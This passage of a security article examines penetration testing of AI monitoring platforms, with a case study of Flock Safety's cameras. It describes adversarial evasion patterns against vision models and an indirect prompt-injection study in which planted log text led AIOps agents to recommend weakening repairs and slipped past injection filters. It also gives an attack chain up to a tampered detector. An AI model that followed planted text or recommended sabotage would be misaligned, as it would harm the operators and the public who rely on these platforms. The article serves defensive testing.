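NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit*, an earlier article in Bahmad's series, cites 2025 figures from HackerOne, which runs bug-bounty programmes, in which firms pay outsiders to report flaws. Valid reports of AI vulnerabilities rose by 210% in a year, and those of prompt injection rose by 540%.

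HackerOne earns money from these programmes, so it benefits when the problem looks large. More importantly, the number of reports rises when more companies invite them and more researchers look, even if the software is no worse. The growth rates don't show how many reports there were at the start or how many systems the researchers examined. The figures are also skewed towards weaknesses that an outsider can reach. A bug-bounty hunter can type instructions into a chatbot but is unlikely to see a water company's training archive.

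NVISO also quotes the 2025 breach report from IBM, which sells security products and services. In that report, 97% of organisations that had suffered an AI-related breach said they lacked proper access controls for AI. This fits with the flaws in Ray and MLflow, but there is no comparison group. If 97% of organisations without a breach also lacked such controls, the figure would not be evidence that missing controls cause breaches.

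CVE counts don't measure how common a weakness is, because each entry describes a flaw in a product, not the number of installations that have it. Ray's missing login has one entry, though it may affect thousands of clusters, while the single Triton chain has three. Severity is also hard to compare when Bishop Fox rates a flaw critical and the maintainer denies that it is a bug.

Penetration-testing firms have better data, since they know which components they tested. But their clients chose to buy a test and set its scope, and the firms want to sell more tests. A firm might report few weaknesses in experiment trackers, perhaps because few clients had included a tracker in the test. Useful statistics on monitoring platforms would include, for each component, the number of platforms on which testers examined it, the number on which they found a serious weakness, and the time each owner took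 to repair it.

The dates of individual cases are more informative about repair. MLflow's fix was available 150 days before CrowdSec saw the first attack on the login bypass. Ray's fix for the web-page flaw came out 264 days before CISA listed it, although attacks may have begun earlier. Two cases are too few to establish a rule, but operators who installed updates monthly would probably have avoided both. A yearly test is a poor substitute for monthly updates. A test in January 2026 would have come before the CVE entry for the MLflow flaw, and the next one about six months after the attacks began.

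### From the experiment tracker to the detector

Suppose a data scientist at the water platform's operator set up an experiment tracker two years ago on a server in the office network. The tracker has no login, and nobody has updated it since. An intruder who gets into the office network, perhaps through a stolen laptop, could use the tracker to reach the detector that every utility relies on.

| Step | What goes wrong | One control that would break the chain |
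|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone on the office network can open the tracker | A login, with access for the data team only |
| 2 | An old flaw lets visitors read files on the tracker's server | Installing the update |
| 3 | One of the files contains a permanent storage key | Temporary credentials that the server never saves in a file |
| 4 | The key allows changes to the detector now in use, as well as to experiments | A key that works only for the experiments folder |
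| 5 | The inference server loads the altered detector at its next restart | A signature check before loading |
| 6 | The altered detector gives every reading a low score, so a burst main raises no alarm | An hourly test with a past leak, and a warning to engineers if the score is low |

Unlike the others, the last control works only after the intruder has succeeded. It limits the time without alarms to about an hour, provided that the intruder hasn't trained the altered detector to recognise the test. Using a different past leak each time makes such training harder.

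Together, these weaknesses amount to a critical finding, even though most are easy to excuse individually because the tracker holds only experiments, the office network is private, and the key has broad rights that the data team once needed.

The testers might also miss the chain because the draft scope for the water platform lists the model registry but not the tracker. The inventory that Harguess and Ward recommend should reveal the tracker, but the testers would then need the operator's written permission to access it. With that permission, they can prove the first four steps on live systems without changing anything. They open the tracker, read the one file that contains the key, and ask the cloud provider what the key may do. They carry out the last two steps on the copy, using a detector that scores every reading zero.

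If the operator can make only one change this week, it should be the narrower key, which probably takes an afternoon and protects the detector however the key leaks. The signature check takes longer to set up, but it also stops an intruder who reaches the stored models by another route.

The registry and the inference server both have to check the signature. If only the registry refuses unsigned files, as the invented test report recommended, the operator can pass the retest and this chain will still work, because the intruder changes the file in storage without going through the registry.

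## What did testing and outside research find on one real platform?

Flaws in shared tools such as Ray and MLflow don't show how secure a whole platform is. Flock Safety, an American company that sells cameras and sensors to police departments, towns and businesses, is a useful case because it commissioned a penetration test and uninvited researchers also studied its products. Flock Safety (2026) reports having more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies as customers. Its licence-plate readers photograph passing cars, and machine-learning models detect and identify the vehicles, so police can search for a car across many towns.

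### The Bishop Fox test, as Flock describes it

The tester was Bishop Fox, the firm that had rated Ray's missing login as critical. It doesn't appear to have published its own letter or report, and only Flock's customers can download the full report and the retest report. The public has to rely on Flock's own summary, which its chief information security officer published on 22 September 2026, almost six months after testing ended.

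Castaldo (2026) reports in *Flock Security Testing 2026* that Bishop Fox ran a white-box test from 12 January to 27 March 2026, with access to all of Flock's source code. He doesn't say how many testers took part, so the dates don't show how much work went into it. The scope included plate readers, pan-tilt-zoom cameras, gunshot detectors, a processing unit called the Compute Box, four software products, the mobile apps and the company's Amazon cloud environment.

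| Severity | Findings | State in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | Fixed, and confirmed by Bishop Fox |
| High | 7 | Fixed, and confirmed by Bishop Fox |
| Medium | 16 | 13 fixed, 2 partly fixed, 1 left open |
| Low | 3 | Fixed |
| No severity given | 8 | Not stated |

The last row comes from adding up Castaldo's figures. He reports 36 findings, but his breakdown totals 28. The other eight may be informational remarks, which testers often list below "low" severity. His breakdown also has 25 fixed findings, but he reports 24 as "fixed and independently confirmed", perhaps because Bishop Fox had yet to confirm one. A customer with the full report could easily resolve both differences.

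The open finding concerns the first generation of Flock's Falcon plate readers, which run Android 8.1, a version that no longer receives regular security updates. Flock decided not to replace the hardware because its engineers can write patches themselves. This works as long as Flock pays people to write them, so a town with old cameras should ask how long Flock will keep doing so.

Castaldo writes most about a fix called Secure Boot, which makes older plate readers check at startup that nobody has altered their software. He doesn't say what the two critical findings were, though Flock had promised in February to communicate the results "transparently". Flock had fixed both flaws by September, so describing each in a sentence would have carried little risk.

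He doesn't name any model or training data either. The code repositories probably include the programs that train and run Flock's models, but a tester can read that code without trying to make a camera misread a plate. The public summary therefore gives a buyer no reason to think anyone attacked the models, although the full report might.

### Device flaws, November 2025

The security researcher Jon Gaines published a paper on Flock's devices on 5 November 2025. It covered plate readers, audio detectors, the Compute Box and Android apps, according to Flock Safety's reply the next day (Flock Safety, 2025). Jalopnik's *How Easy Is It To Hack Flock Cameras?* reports that Gaines bought a used camera online, and that anyone holding the device could access its internal data and install software. The YouTuber Benn Jordan, who checked the research on video, said this took under 30 seconds.

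SimeonOnSecurity's *50+ Critical Security Vulnerabilities Expose Nation’s Largest Private Surveillance Network*, a blog post written in an alarmed tone, lists 51 findings, 22 of them with CVE numbers. One finding was that Flock had left a readable key for an outside logging service in an app on its license plate readers. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59405* (2025) rates the severity of that flaw as 7.5 out of 10, or "high".

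Flock replied that an attacker would need physical access and close knowledge of the hardware. In March 2026 Castaldo added that the findings were legitimate but all low-severity, and that Flock's own team already knew of them. Castaldo also said the device had never been in a customer's hands or received normal updates. The point about updates is fair, since a camera that never connects to Flock's cloud will lack fixes that working cameras have.

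The "low severity" label is harder to accept, because Bishop Fox rated the old Android version as medium, and Castaldo himself describes it as the same general issue that an independent researcher raised in 2025.

The origin of the device is also in dispute. Flock has claimed that someone who reported flaws in March 2025 had acquired a device by "illegal, unauthorized means". Van Pelt, a critic of the company, presumes in *Trust Me, Bro* that Flock meant Gaines. If Jalopnik is right that Gaines bought the device second-hand, he was doing ordinary research on a device he owned.

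### The map of 335,701 devices

On 13 November 2025 another researcher, Joshua Michael, told Flock that its website gave visitors an access token without asking them to log in. The token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key, opened data that Flock kept with ArcGIS, another company's mapping service. Tom's Hardware's *Flock seeks to have security researchers' map of Flock cameras taken down* reports that Michael wrote three times before Flock replied that it was assessing the findings.

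Michael kept a copy of Flock's device list and published it as a map in September 2026. The list has 335,701 entries, which Tom's Hardware describes as cameras. Jalopnik's *Flock Forces Website Showing Camera Locations To Shut Down, Because 'Transparency Matters'* breaks the figure down into 175,269 plate readers, 44,116 pan-tilt-zoom cameras, 27,341 audio detectors and other equipment, some of it only planned or already out of service. TechRadar's *Proton is hosting a Flock map* reports that a version of the map hosted by the privacy company Proton shows about 214,000 devices in active use. *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline* (Mazurov, 2026) reports that Mazurov checked the data by visiting six random locations in Arizona and found a Flock camera at each.

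A complete list of sensors helps anyone who wants to avoid or damage them. But the cameras are in public view, and volunteers had already mapped more than 140,000 plate readers from Flock and its competitors, so the extra harm is smaller than a reader might infer from the headline number.

Flock says it fixed the flaw in December 2025, while Tom's Hardware puts the fix in January, after Michael had published his findings. The copied list dates from December. If that date is right, the token still worked more than two weeks after his first email, and he was still collecting data after he had demonstrated the flaw.

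Michael described his testing as non-intrusive and limited to addresses that required no login. Flock's lawyers call it unlawful access. Reporting the flaw was a service to Flock and its customers. But he kept the whole list for ten months and then published it, which went well beyond what he needed to prove the flaw, and disclosure policies commonly forbid this.

### Exposed video feeds, late 2025

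Jordan then came across live feeds from Flock's Condor cameras on the open internet, with no password. Condor cameras can pan, tilt and zoom, and they use AI to follow moving objects. Jalopnik counted at least 60 exposed cameras. WPTV's *Flock Safety exposed live police camera feeds in internet data breach* reports that outsiders could watch the live video and about a month of recordings, and could delete recordings. Schneier (2026), in *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras*, quotes reporters who watched a camera zoom in on a man on rollerblades and track him until he appeared on a second exposed camera.

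Flock called this an "isolated configuration issue". It told police departments that the affected cameras were part of a routine trial of compatibility with mobile phone networks, and that it had promptly corrected them. The explanation is plausible, but the cameras were filming real people in public. The ability to delete recordings is also dangerous, because missing footage is as easy to overlook as a suppressed alert.

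### The stolen camera, September 2026

The next disclosure came from a group calling itself stegan0gram, which took down and stole a working plate reader, copied its storage and gave the data to the news outlets Wired and 404 Media. The New Republic's *Hacked Data Shows What Flock Cameras Really Record* reports that one member told Wired the group had "liberated hardware in the field". No disclosure programme would authorise this, and public interest in the results doesn't make it security research in the sense that Gaines's work was.

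The camera recorded about 50,200 vehicles and 1.6 million images in 21 days, according to Security Today's *Hackers Reverse Engineer Stolen Flock Surveillance Camera Data* (2026). The Russian technology magazine Хакер (2026) reports that the group found an encryption key on the device and used it to open the photos and videos. Flock had previously said that encryption protected the data and that physical access would not expose footage, because images stay on the camera only briefly before upload.

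Secure Boot might not have prevented this. It stops altered software from starting, but a thief who reads the storage directly can still decrypt the images if the key is stored with them. The reports don't establish whether the stolen camera had received the update.

This is the only one of the four cases in which anyone examined Flock's models. Wired's journalists took the vision models from the copied files and ran them separately. Because the camera pointed down at the road, the models detected people in only 11 of 27,321 short videos from it, and all of them were motorcyclists. The plate detector sometimes mistook stickers for plates, and once made the same mistake with a flag patch on a motorcyclist's bag.

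Those are ordinary model errors, since nobody was trying to cause them. The stolen model files make it much easier for an attacker to cause errors deliberately, because the attacker can use the detector's own parameters to search for an image that fools it, with no rate limit. The search would cover only part of the system, because the models that read plate numbers and recognise makes run on Flock's servers. But if the camera doesn't detect a car, the car's image may never reach those servers.

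A cybercrime expert formerly with the US Secret Service told Sinkewicz (2026, *Former Secret Service cybercrime expert weighs in on privacy*) that the theft did not amount to a breach of Flock's cloud network, and nothing published so far contradicts him.

### The claim that there was never a breach

In January 2026 Flock said its cloud platform "has never experienced a data breach". It also made the broader claim that no attacker had ever accessed or taken customer data, which it has since contradicted. *Flock now says it got hacked mere weeks before Bishop Fox arrived* (Van Pelt, 2026) quotes a letter of 25 September in which Flock's lawyers accuse Michael of obtaining confidential information belonging to Flock and its customers. A notice to customers adds that he took the data from "a third party map service" and that no plate images, video or criminal justice records were exposed.

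Flock's narrower claim is true only if the map service doesn't count as part of its cloud platform. That distinction won't matter much to a police department whose camera locations are now public.

Michael argues that Flock either knew about the copying and kept quiet, or never noticed it. Flock says that when it closed his report, it had no sign of unauthorised access. This seems believable, because the requests went to another company's service, whose logs Flock may not have checked. It also means Flock knew the key had been available to strangers and still failed to establish whether anyone had used it.

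Van Pelt also criticizes the test. Three days before the lawyers' letter, Castaldo had written that none of Bishop Fox's findings led to outsiders accessing customer data. Van Pelt replies that Flock could know this only if somebody had searched for past access, and that nine critical or high-severity flaws probably didn't all appear in the weeks between Michael's download and the test. Both points are reasonable, but they are criticisms of Flock more than of Bishop Fox. Finding out what somebody did last November requires examining old logs, a separate job that Flock would have had to order. By Flock's dates, the map flaw was also gone before the test began.

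### Findings compared with the test's scope

Castaldo lists what the test included and mentions no exclusions. The table can therefore only separate the parts he names from those he doesn't, and no finding can be labelled "excluded".

| Outside finding | Stated scope | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in plate readers, audio detectors and the Compute Box | Covered | Castaldo names all three |
| Access token on Flock's website | Probably covered | Testers had all the source code |
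| Data held by the map service | Not stated | Castaldo names only the Amazon cloud |
| Exposed Condor feeds | Partly covered | He names pan-tilt-zoom cameras, but not units on trial with phone networks |
| Images and encryption key on the stolen camera | Covered | He names plate readers |
| Vision models on the stolen camera | Not stated | He names no model |
| Police accounts without a second login step | Not stated | He names the software, but not customers' settings |

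Most of the outside findings predate the test, so the table can't show what Bishop Fox missed. Buyers can still use it to decide what to ask about.

Field devices belong in scope because they are easy to obtain. Gaines needed only a second-hand camera, and stegan0gram only had to take one off a pole. Testers should assume that an attacker has a device and work out what the attacker could get from it. In this case, that included three weeks of images and several AI models, but apparently no access to the cloud. One camera is weak evidence about the whole fleet, though, because camera models and software versions differ.

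Flock could have asked testers to check which map service keys its own website exposed and what those keys gave access to, even with the supplier's servers off limits. The case also suggests that supplier contracts should specify who reads the access logs after a key leaks.

Customers' settings are the hardest part for a test to cover. Jordan pointed out in the video that Flock let police departments do without multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password, such as a code sent to a phone. Flock said 3% of its law enforcement customers had declined it, which is about 150 if the percentage is of 5,000 agencies. Flock made multi-factor authentication compulsory in August 2026, nine months after the video.

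A few weak accounts matter more on a platform where customers share data. More than 2,000 organisations had access to the cameras of Alpharetta, Georgia, according to Wired reporting cited by The New Republic. A stolen password from any one of those organisations might be enough to look up cars there. Jordan also found what appeared to be police accounts for sale on a Russian-language forum, although nobody has publicly confirmed that they worked.

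Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, said in OPB's *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (2026) that cities control how long data is kept and who can see it. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* describes police departments, which are Flock customers, that also leaked data without any intruder, by releasing search records without blacking out the licence plates. A test with two carefully configured accounts won't show how thousands of agencies have set up theirs. The vendor can count risky settings across all customers, or remove the choice, as Flock eventually did with logins.

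### What disclosure programmes and bug bounties add

Outside researchers have no agreed scope or end date, so they can look at anything publicly reachable at any time, including systems the owner has forgotten. A vulnerability disclosure programme sets out where to report a flaw and which rules to follow, and the owner often promises not to sue researchers who follow them. In a bug bounty, the owner also pays for reported flaws.

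Castaldo (2026), in *Holding Ourselves to the Highest Standard to Protect Community Data*, invites outsiders to use Flock's disclosure programme but refuses them access to internal systems. Flock reserves that access for firms with recognised credentials, liability insurance, audited data handling and staff who have passed fingerprint checks. These conditions are sensible for anyone who might see criminal evidence, but they did not affect the work of Gaines, Michael and Jordan, who did not need Flock to give them access.

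Flock received Michael's first email 60 days before Bishop Fox started work, and paid nothing for it. A programme for receiving such messages depends on how well staff respond to them. Customers also need to hear about the results, but van Pelt found on 3 October 2026 that Flock's security advisories page still listed no advisories.

A similar delay occurred at Meari, a Chinese manufacturer whose baby monitors and security cameras other companies sell under their own brands. Digitec, a Swiss retailer with its own news pages, reports that the researcher Sammy Azdoufal could reach 1.1 million of Meari's devices in 118 countries. The cameras sent their data through a message service that didn't limit subscribers to their own device, and the Android app contained a key that worked for all the cameras.

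Meari ignored Azdoufal until he found the contact details of its 678 employees on an exposed server, and then it responded, apparently with a threat. It later fixed most of the flaws and paid him €24,000, or about two cents per exposed camera. The payment came at the end, so it can't have motivated him to look. A published bounty might have attracted someone sooner, but the larger failure was that nobody acted on his first messages.

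Legal threats can also discourage researchers from reporting flaws. *Flock is using trademark law to silence critics*, by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, reports that a contractor for Flock filed a trademark complaint against the site the day after Michael's map appeared, and that the lawyers' letter about unauthorised access followed a day later. Flock has a legitimate complaint about the copied data. The trademark claim looks much weaker, because the site opened with a notice that it was not connected with the company. After this response, the next researcher to find a flaw may decide that telling Flock isn't worth the trouble.

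Outside research can't replace a commissioned test. Researchers study what interests them, with no guarantee that they cover every component, and a lack of reports may mean only that nobody looked. They also can't lawfully send false readings to a live platform or alter its training data, so they will rarely find out whether an attacker could.

The water platform's operator could run a disclosure programme for little more than the cost of a monitored mailbox, as long as it promises to answer reports within three working days. It should fix the flaws found in the yearly test before offering a bounty, because it would otherwise be paying outside researchers to report flaws it had already paid testers to find.

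## Can the monitored data itself be used to attack the platform?

Monitoring platforms normally take in data that outsiders can influence. Researchers who studied Flock looked for ways into its cameras and data stores, but every driver who passes a plate reader already adds data to the system. An intrusion detector can't limit its input to account holders, as a bank's website can, because it has to process traffic from strangers, including the attackers it is meant to catch. The water platform takes in pressure readings that customers change whenever they open a tap, and fault notes that contractors type in the field.

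Access controls help less against attacks through the monitored data than against other attacks. Even if every gateway has its own credential, a thief can tamper with the pipe beside a sensor, and the gateway will sign and encrypt the misleading pressure reading like any other.

An outsider can use monitored data to hide something from the detector (evasion) or to mislead the language model that reads the alerts (indirect prompt injection). Neither attack requires a stolen password or a flaw in the server software.

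### Staying below the threshold

An attacker can evade a detector with any input whose score stays below the alarm threshold, even if the input looks abnormal to a person. The easiest way to make one is to change features that the model relies on but that don't matter for the attacker's purpose.

In 2019, researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber studied an antivirus product from Cylance that scored files with a learned model. They found that the model was strongly biased towards rating files as harmless if they resembled a particular video game. When they added text from the game to known malware, the product rated most of the altered files they tried as harmless. The malware still worked because the computer never ran the extra text. A tester at the water platform should check which of the detector's 20 features a thief could change while still stealing as much water. There may be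 few, since the features depend on real pipes.

The 2026 project noRecognition shows how hard it is to reproduce a result from a computer on the street. Its founder, the security professional Bill Swearingen, trained a program to generate high-contrast patterns that make vision models miss people and cars. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports 31.7 million tests against eleven targets. In one example, a model detected a person in an ordinary T-shirt with a score of 0.89, but did not detect the person in a printed garment because the score fell below the threshold of 0.25.

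Those scores come from digital tests in which a computer simulated the printing and the camera, and the attack program had full access to the models' parameters. In the best result against a detector taken from a real camera, the detector missed in 148 of 240 attempts (61.7%), with a sampling error of about six percentage points either way. More simulated attempts would reduce that error, but they wouldn't show what happens in rain, in glare or at an odd angle.

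The public road test took place on 7 August 2026 at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas. A 2009 Toyota Yaris wrapped in one of the patterns drove past a Flock camera, and according to the project the camera raised no alert. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* points out that this was one test on one camera, and that nobody has published an independent audit, the raw logs or a complete video. A single success is statistically compatible with a pattern that works only 5% of the time. It is also unclear how often the same camera misses an unwrapped Yaris.

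There are other reasons for caution. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East (2026) that a pattern that beats one model often won't beat several others, and that he hasn't found one that beats all eleven. Accounts of the targets also differ. Centrum.cz calls them production models, while an Israeli news report, Srugim's *השיטה שהופכת אנשים ל"בלתי נראים" למצלמות מעקב*, describes them as open-source algorithms, some of them similar to those in commercial cameras. Swearingen also sells clothing with the patterns, so he benefits if people believe they work.

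A driver also usually has to evade more than one camera. If each of five cameras on a route independently missed the car 61.7% of the time, the car would pass all five unnoticed only about 9% of the time. Similarly, a water thief has to keep the score low for as long as the theft lasts.

The project is good evidence that vision models have this weakness, but only weak evidence that a particular car can escape a particular camera network. An evasion test run entirely on a computer has the same limit, so the water platform's tester should send at least a few of the disguised readings through a real gateway.

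### Planting text for a language model

Indirect prompt injection works because a language model can't reliably distinguish a command from a sentence in a log. NVISO explains that the model receives its operator's instructions and any retrieved text as one stream of tokens (word fragments), with no separation of privileges. Allahbakhsh and colleagues mention two methods meant to restore the separation, Instruction Hierarchy and StruQ, but consider that separation fragile and hard to validate in multi-step workflows.

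The most relevant experiment for monitoring platforms is in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025). AIOps is the use of AI to keep computer systems running. Agents built on language models read telemetry (logs, performance figures and records of requests), work out why something has failed, and then recommend a repair or carry it out. *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier on Security, 2025) classes the attack as one on the integrity of inputs.

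The researchers acted as outsiders who knew only what the system's public interface reveals. They sent faulty requests, because software commonly logs errors together with the text that caused them. The requests contained a false but plausible explanation of the errors, followed by a suggested repair that would weaken the system, such as going back to an old software version with a known flaw. The burst of errors also set off an alert, which started the agent's investigation, and the agent found the planted explanation in the logs. On one application, 120 requests left planted text in 29 telemetry entries.

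The 2026 USENIX Security Symposium version of the study reports 180 trials, with five runs for each combination of three test applications, two agent designs, two language models and three harmful repairs. A trial counted as a success if the agent proposed the attacker's repair. The researchers used another language model to judge success and found no mistakes in the 20 verdicts they checked by hand.

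| Trials | Attack success |
|---|---|
| All | 90% |
| Social network | 97% |
| Online shop | 92% |
| Hotel booking | 82% |
| Agents using GPT-4o | 96% |
| Agents using GPT-4.1 | 84% |

The figures are slightly inconsistent, though this hardly affects the conclusion. Pasquini and colleagues also count 20 failures, 13 of them on the hotel application, which would make the overall rate 89% and the hotel rate 78%.

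The hotel application was the hardest target because outsiders could write only web addresses into its telemetry, and encoding the addresses garbled the planted text. Operators can apply this finding by restricting what outsiders can write, which is often easier than making a model less susceptible to planted text. The attack failed more often against GPT-4.1 than against the older GPT-4o. Both models are now old, so the 90% figure is probably a poor estimate for an agent built today. The test systems also had no defences against this attack in the main trials.

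The researchers then tried ten stock injections on the social network with GPT-4o. These injections try to replace the agent's task with another. Each was run three times and none worked, and in just over half of the runs the agent identified the text as malicious. The tailored text probably did better because it fitted the agent's task of finding a cause and a repair. That text also got past Microsoft's PromptShields and Meta's Prompt-Guard2, two filters meant to catch injected instructions.

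### Removing what outsiders wrote

Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence called AIOpsShield. Before the agent is deployed, the operator sends a harmless marker through every public entry point and looks for it in the telemetry to find which fields outsiders can write to. The software then builds a template for each affected type of entry. When the agent later requests telemetry, the software replaces the contents of those fields with neutral labels, such as "User#12". The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still see, for example, that one user caused forty errors.

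The three applications needed 84, 12 and 132 templates. When the researchers repeated their attacks with the defence in place, none succeeded. They didn't report any new attacks designed to defeat the defence. They acknowledge that it can fail if the operator overlooks an entry point or if telemetry has no regular structure. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who tampers with the agent's tools.

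The defence assumes that text from users contributes little to diagnosing a fault. The researchers found no meaningful loss of performance on their benchmark, but the water platform would be a less favourable case. Its operator could replace device names with labels and lose almost nothing, but a contractor's note that a valve sticks in cold weather may be exactly what the engineer needs. The operator would have to either leave the notes out of the summary and show them separately, or accept that whoever writes a note can influence the summariser.

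### When a fooled model counts as a penetration

The agents in the telemetry study recommended sabotage although nobody had broken in. A tester who reports such a result needs to know whether to call it a penetration. In July 2026, Allahbakhsh and colleagues proposed defining penetration as feasibly causing an AI-enabled system, under a stated threat model, to behave in a way that is shaped by a learned model and violates an operational objective. An operational objective is an outcome the system must preserve even under attack.

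Their main example is a hypothetical assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts investigate alerts about a company's network. The assistant summarises alerts, recommends a severity rating for each and prepares escalations, but a person has to approve destructive actions. The attacker has no account and can't change the model. No results are given for the example. The table applies the definition's four conditions to this example and to the Yaris at Def Con.

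| Condition | Security assistant | Wrapped car |
|---|---|---|
| Stated threat model | An outsider can write text that the assistant will later read | A driver can cover the car but can't touch the camera |
| Feasible path | Text in a web page, log field or email header | A printed wrap |
| Observable behaviour shaped by a model | The assistant rates a serious incident as harmless or omits evidence | The camera reportedly raises no alert, but the logs are unpublished |
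| Violated objective | A serious incident doesn't reach an analyst | Depends on what the camera's owner expects it to catch |

The definition is most useful for separating attacks from ordinary errors. Like OWASP, Allahbakhsh and colleagues have the tester start with a normal run, in this case a known serious alert without planted text. The tester then adds the text and repeats the run many times. If the text changes the assistant's behaviour but the incident still reaches an analyst, Allahbakhsh and colleagues would report a susceptibility instead of a penetration. If the assistant fails without a feasible attack, the problem is one for quality assurance.

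However, a single clean run, without planted text, isn't enough for a model whose answers vary. In the invented test of the water platform, the summariser played down a burst main in 7 of 20 runs with planted text. Suppose it also did so in 3 of 20 clean runs. If the planted text had no effect, chance alone would produce at least this large an excess of failures with it about one time in seven. If only 1 of the 20 clean runs had failed, that probability would be about 2%. The tester should therefore do as many clean runs as runs with planted text.

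Deciding who sets the objectives is harder. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want objectives fixed before testing in high-impact settings and admit that these are partly a matter of values, but they don't say who should make the final decision. If the operator of the water platform chose "no alert is ever deleted", a summary that made a burst main easy to miss would pass. A utility would more likely choose "an engineer sees every burst main within five minutes". Customers should write the objectives, or at least approve them, because they bear the consequences.

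Some security professionals will object that "penetration" means getting into a system. The wider definition would cover someone who fools a face-recognition gate with a mask, which most people would call fraud. Calling a finding "penetration" could also start a dispute about an intrusion that never happened, because a utility's insurance policy or its duty to notify a regulator may depend on whether there was unauthorised access.

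The definition is also too narrow because it requires behaviour shaped by a model, even though Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe conventional penetration as a special case of it. A tester who reads another utility's alerts through a faulty permission check has achieved a serious conventional penetration without involving a model.

It is better to keep "penetration" for unauthorised access and report the other results as induced failures, using the four conditions to decide what qualifies. The conditions matter more than the label because they prevent a tester from presenting one odd answer as a critical finding and make it harder for an operator to dismiss a repeatable attack as a model error.

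### How many runs a test needs

Suppose a tester tries an attack on the summariser 300 times and it never works. If the attack succeeds with probability p on each independent run, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300, which falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is no higher than about 1%. When every run fails, dividing three by the number of runs gives approximately the same upper limit.

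A low success rate is less reassuring when the attacker gets more tries than the tester. At a true rate of 1%, the chance that 1,000 independent tries all fail is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%, so the attacker has a 99.996% chance of succeeding at least once. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of clean runs, assuming that each run takes 30 seconds.

| Clean runs | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 tries at that rate | Testing time |
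|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | Above 99.9% | 10 minutes |
| 300 | 1% | Above 99.9% | 2.5 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 25 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9.5% | 10 days |
| 58,400 | 0.005% | 5% | 20 days |

Twenty clean runs are too few for a retest, because a repair that only cut the summariser's failure rate from 35% to 10% would still pass about one time in eight. Where a single failure could flood a street, 300 runs are a reasonable minimum, since they fit into an afternoon and have a 95% chance of revealing an attack that works 1% of the time. Beyond that, the right number depends on how many tries an attacker would get. A contractor who can submit a few fault notes a month is a much smaller threat than a stranger who can send a thousand web requests in an hour.

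The table applies only to the summariser. For the anomaly detector, the tester has to vary the readings, so the usefulness of a count of clean runs depends on which readings the tester chose.

### Attackers who learn from failure

The calculation assumes that every try has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures, but real attackers change their approach when something fails. According to Srugim, Swearingen says that every failure improves his model. His program altered a pattern each time a detector recognised it. He also keeps his strongest patterns unpublished so that camera companies can't retrain on them, so a tester who used only the published patterns would be testing the platform with weaker ones.

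The telemetry study shows how large the error can be. A tester who had tried only the ten stock injections would have seen about 30 failures in a row and calculated a maximum success rate of about 10%. That limit would have applied only to those ten injections, and the tailored attack succeeded in 97% of trials on the same application. Similarly, NVISO describes a chatbot that passed its tests against known tricks but revealed its hidden instructions two days after launch, because a user had found a variation that the test suite didn't include.

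How a tester divides the runs therefore affects the chance of finding a weakness. Suppose that one approach in ten works almost every time and the others never do. A tester who picks one approach at random and runs it 300 times, which takes 2.5 hours, has a 90% chance of seeing no success. In the same time, the tester could run ten approaches 30 times each, which lowers the chance of missing the weakness to 35%, or thirty approaches ten times each, which lowers it to 4%.

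Even the last plan relies on the approaches being a random sample, but they come from one or two people with similar training. Testers should spend part of the time improving whichever approach came closest to working. The report should then describe the approaches and how they changed, because "300 attempts, no successes" could refer to any of these plans.

Defenders can also learn from an attacker's attempts. If the operator notices the first strange fault note and blocks its author, the attacker never gets 1,000 tries. The telemetry study gives a reason not to rely on this, because the errors that accompanied that attack helped it by triggering the agent.

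### Permissions, approval and raw data

Testers can establish much more about the limits around a model, because ordinary software enforces them. NVISO recommends giving the model as few permissions as possible and testing whether its behaviour stays within bounds. Suppose the water platform's ticket system offers twelve actions and the summariser should be able to use only two, reading a ticket and drafting one. A tester can try the other ten from the summariser's account, using the direct requests that OWASP recommends. If the system rejects all ten, it will keep rejecting them until somebody changes the settings. Until then, no planted text, including attacks not yet invented, can make the summariser close a ticket or dispatch a crew through that account.

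Testers can check almost as easily that a ticket can't reach a repair crew without a person's approval, but it is harder to find out whether that approval is an effective safeguard. In the telemetry study, agents often added true details that the attacker hadn't supplied to the false explanation, such as the exact version of the server software. A reviewer who recognised those details would have more reason to trust the rest. Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider approval a stronger control when the reviewer sees independent evidence and has the time and authority to disagree.

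The tester can assess the approval step on the copy by giving misleading summaries to operators who have agreed to take part. If eight out of ten operators approve the ticket without opening the original alert, that small sample is enough to show that the step is weak.

Requiring approval for actions also does not protect against a failure to act, which is often the worst failure of a monitoring platform. If the summariser describes a burst main as routine maintenance, nobody receives an urgent ticket to approve or reject. The operator should therefore require a person's approval before the summariser can lower an alert's priority, and the tester should try to get a priority lowered without that approval.

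People also need to be able to see the raw data. The patterns on the Yaris don't stop a camera from recording, and Bitdefender notes that a person watching the video would still see a car. AIOpsShield changes only what the agent reads and leaves the original telemetry for people to inspect. On the water platform, the tester can check that the console shows the original alert beside the summary and that the summariser's account can't edit or delete the original.

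This doesn't help when a thief evades the detector, because there is no alert to display and nobody watches 4,000 sensors by eye. A fixed rule outside the model can limit the damage, such as one that raises an alarm whenever the pressure in a large main falls below a set level, whatever the detector's score. The tester can check this rule on the copy with one reading just above the level and one just below. The rule will miss small leaks, but a thief could hide a burst main only by falsifying the readings from every sensor where the pressure falls below that level.

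## Why does a test seldom reveal data poisoning?

Penetration testers rarely catch data poisoning because they examine the current model, whereas poisoning works through a training job that ran before they arrived or will run after they leave. Someone who plans to steal water for years may care less about fooling today's detector than about corrupting later detectors trained on the same false readings, because that effect can last for months after the readings stop.

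### Sabotage, targeted poisoning and backdoors

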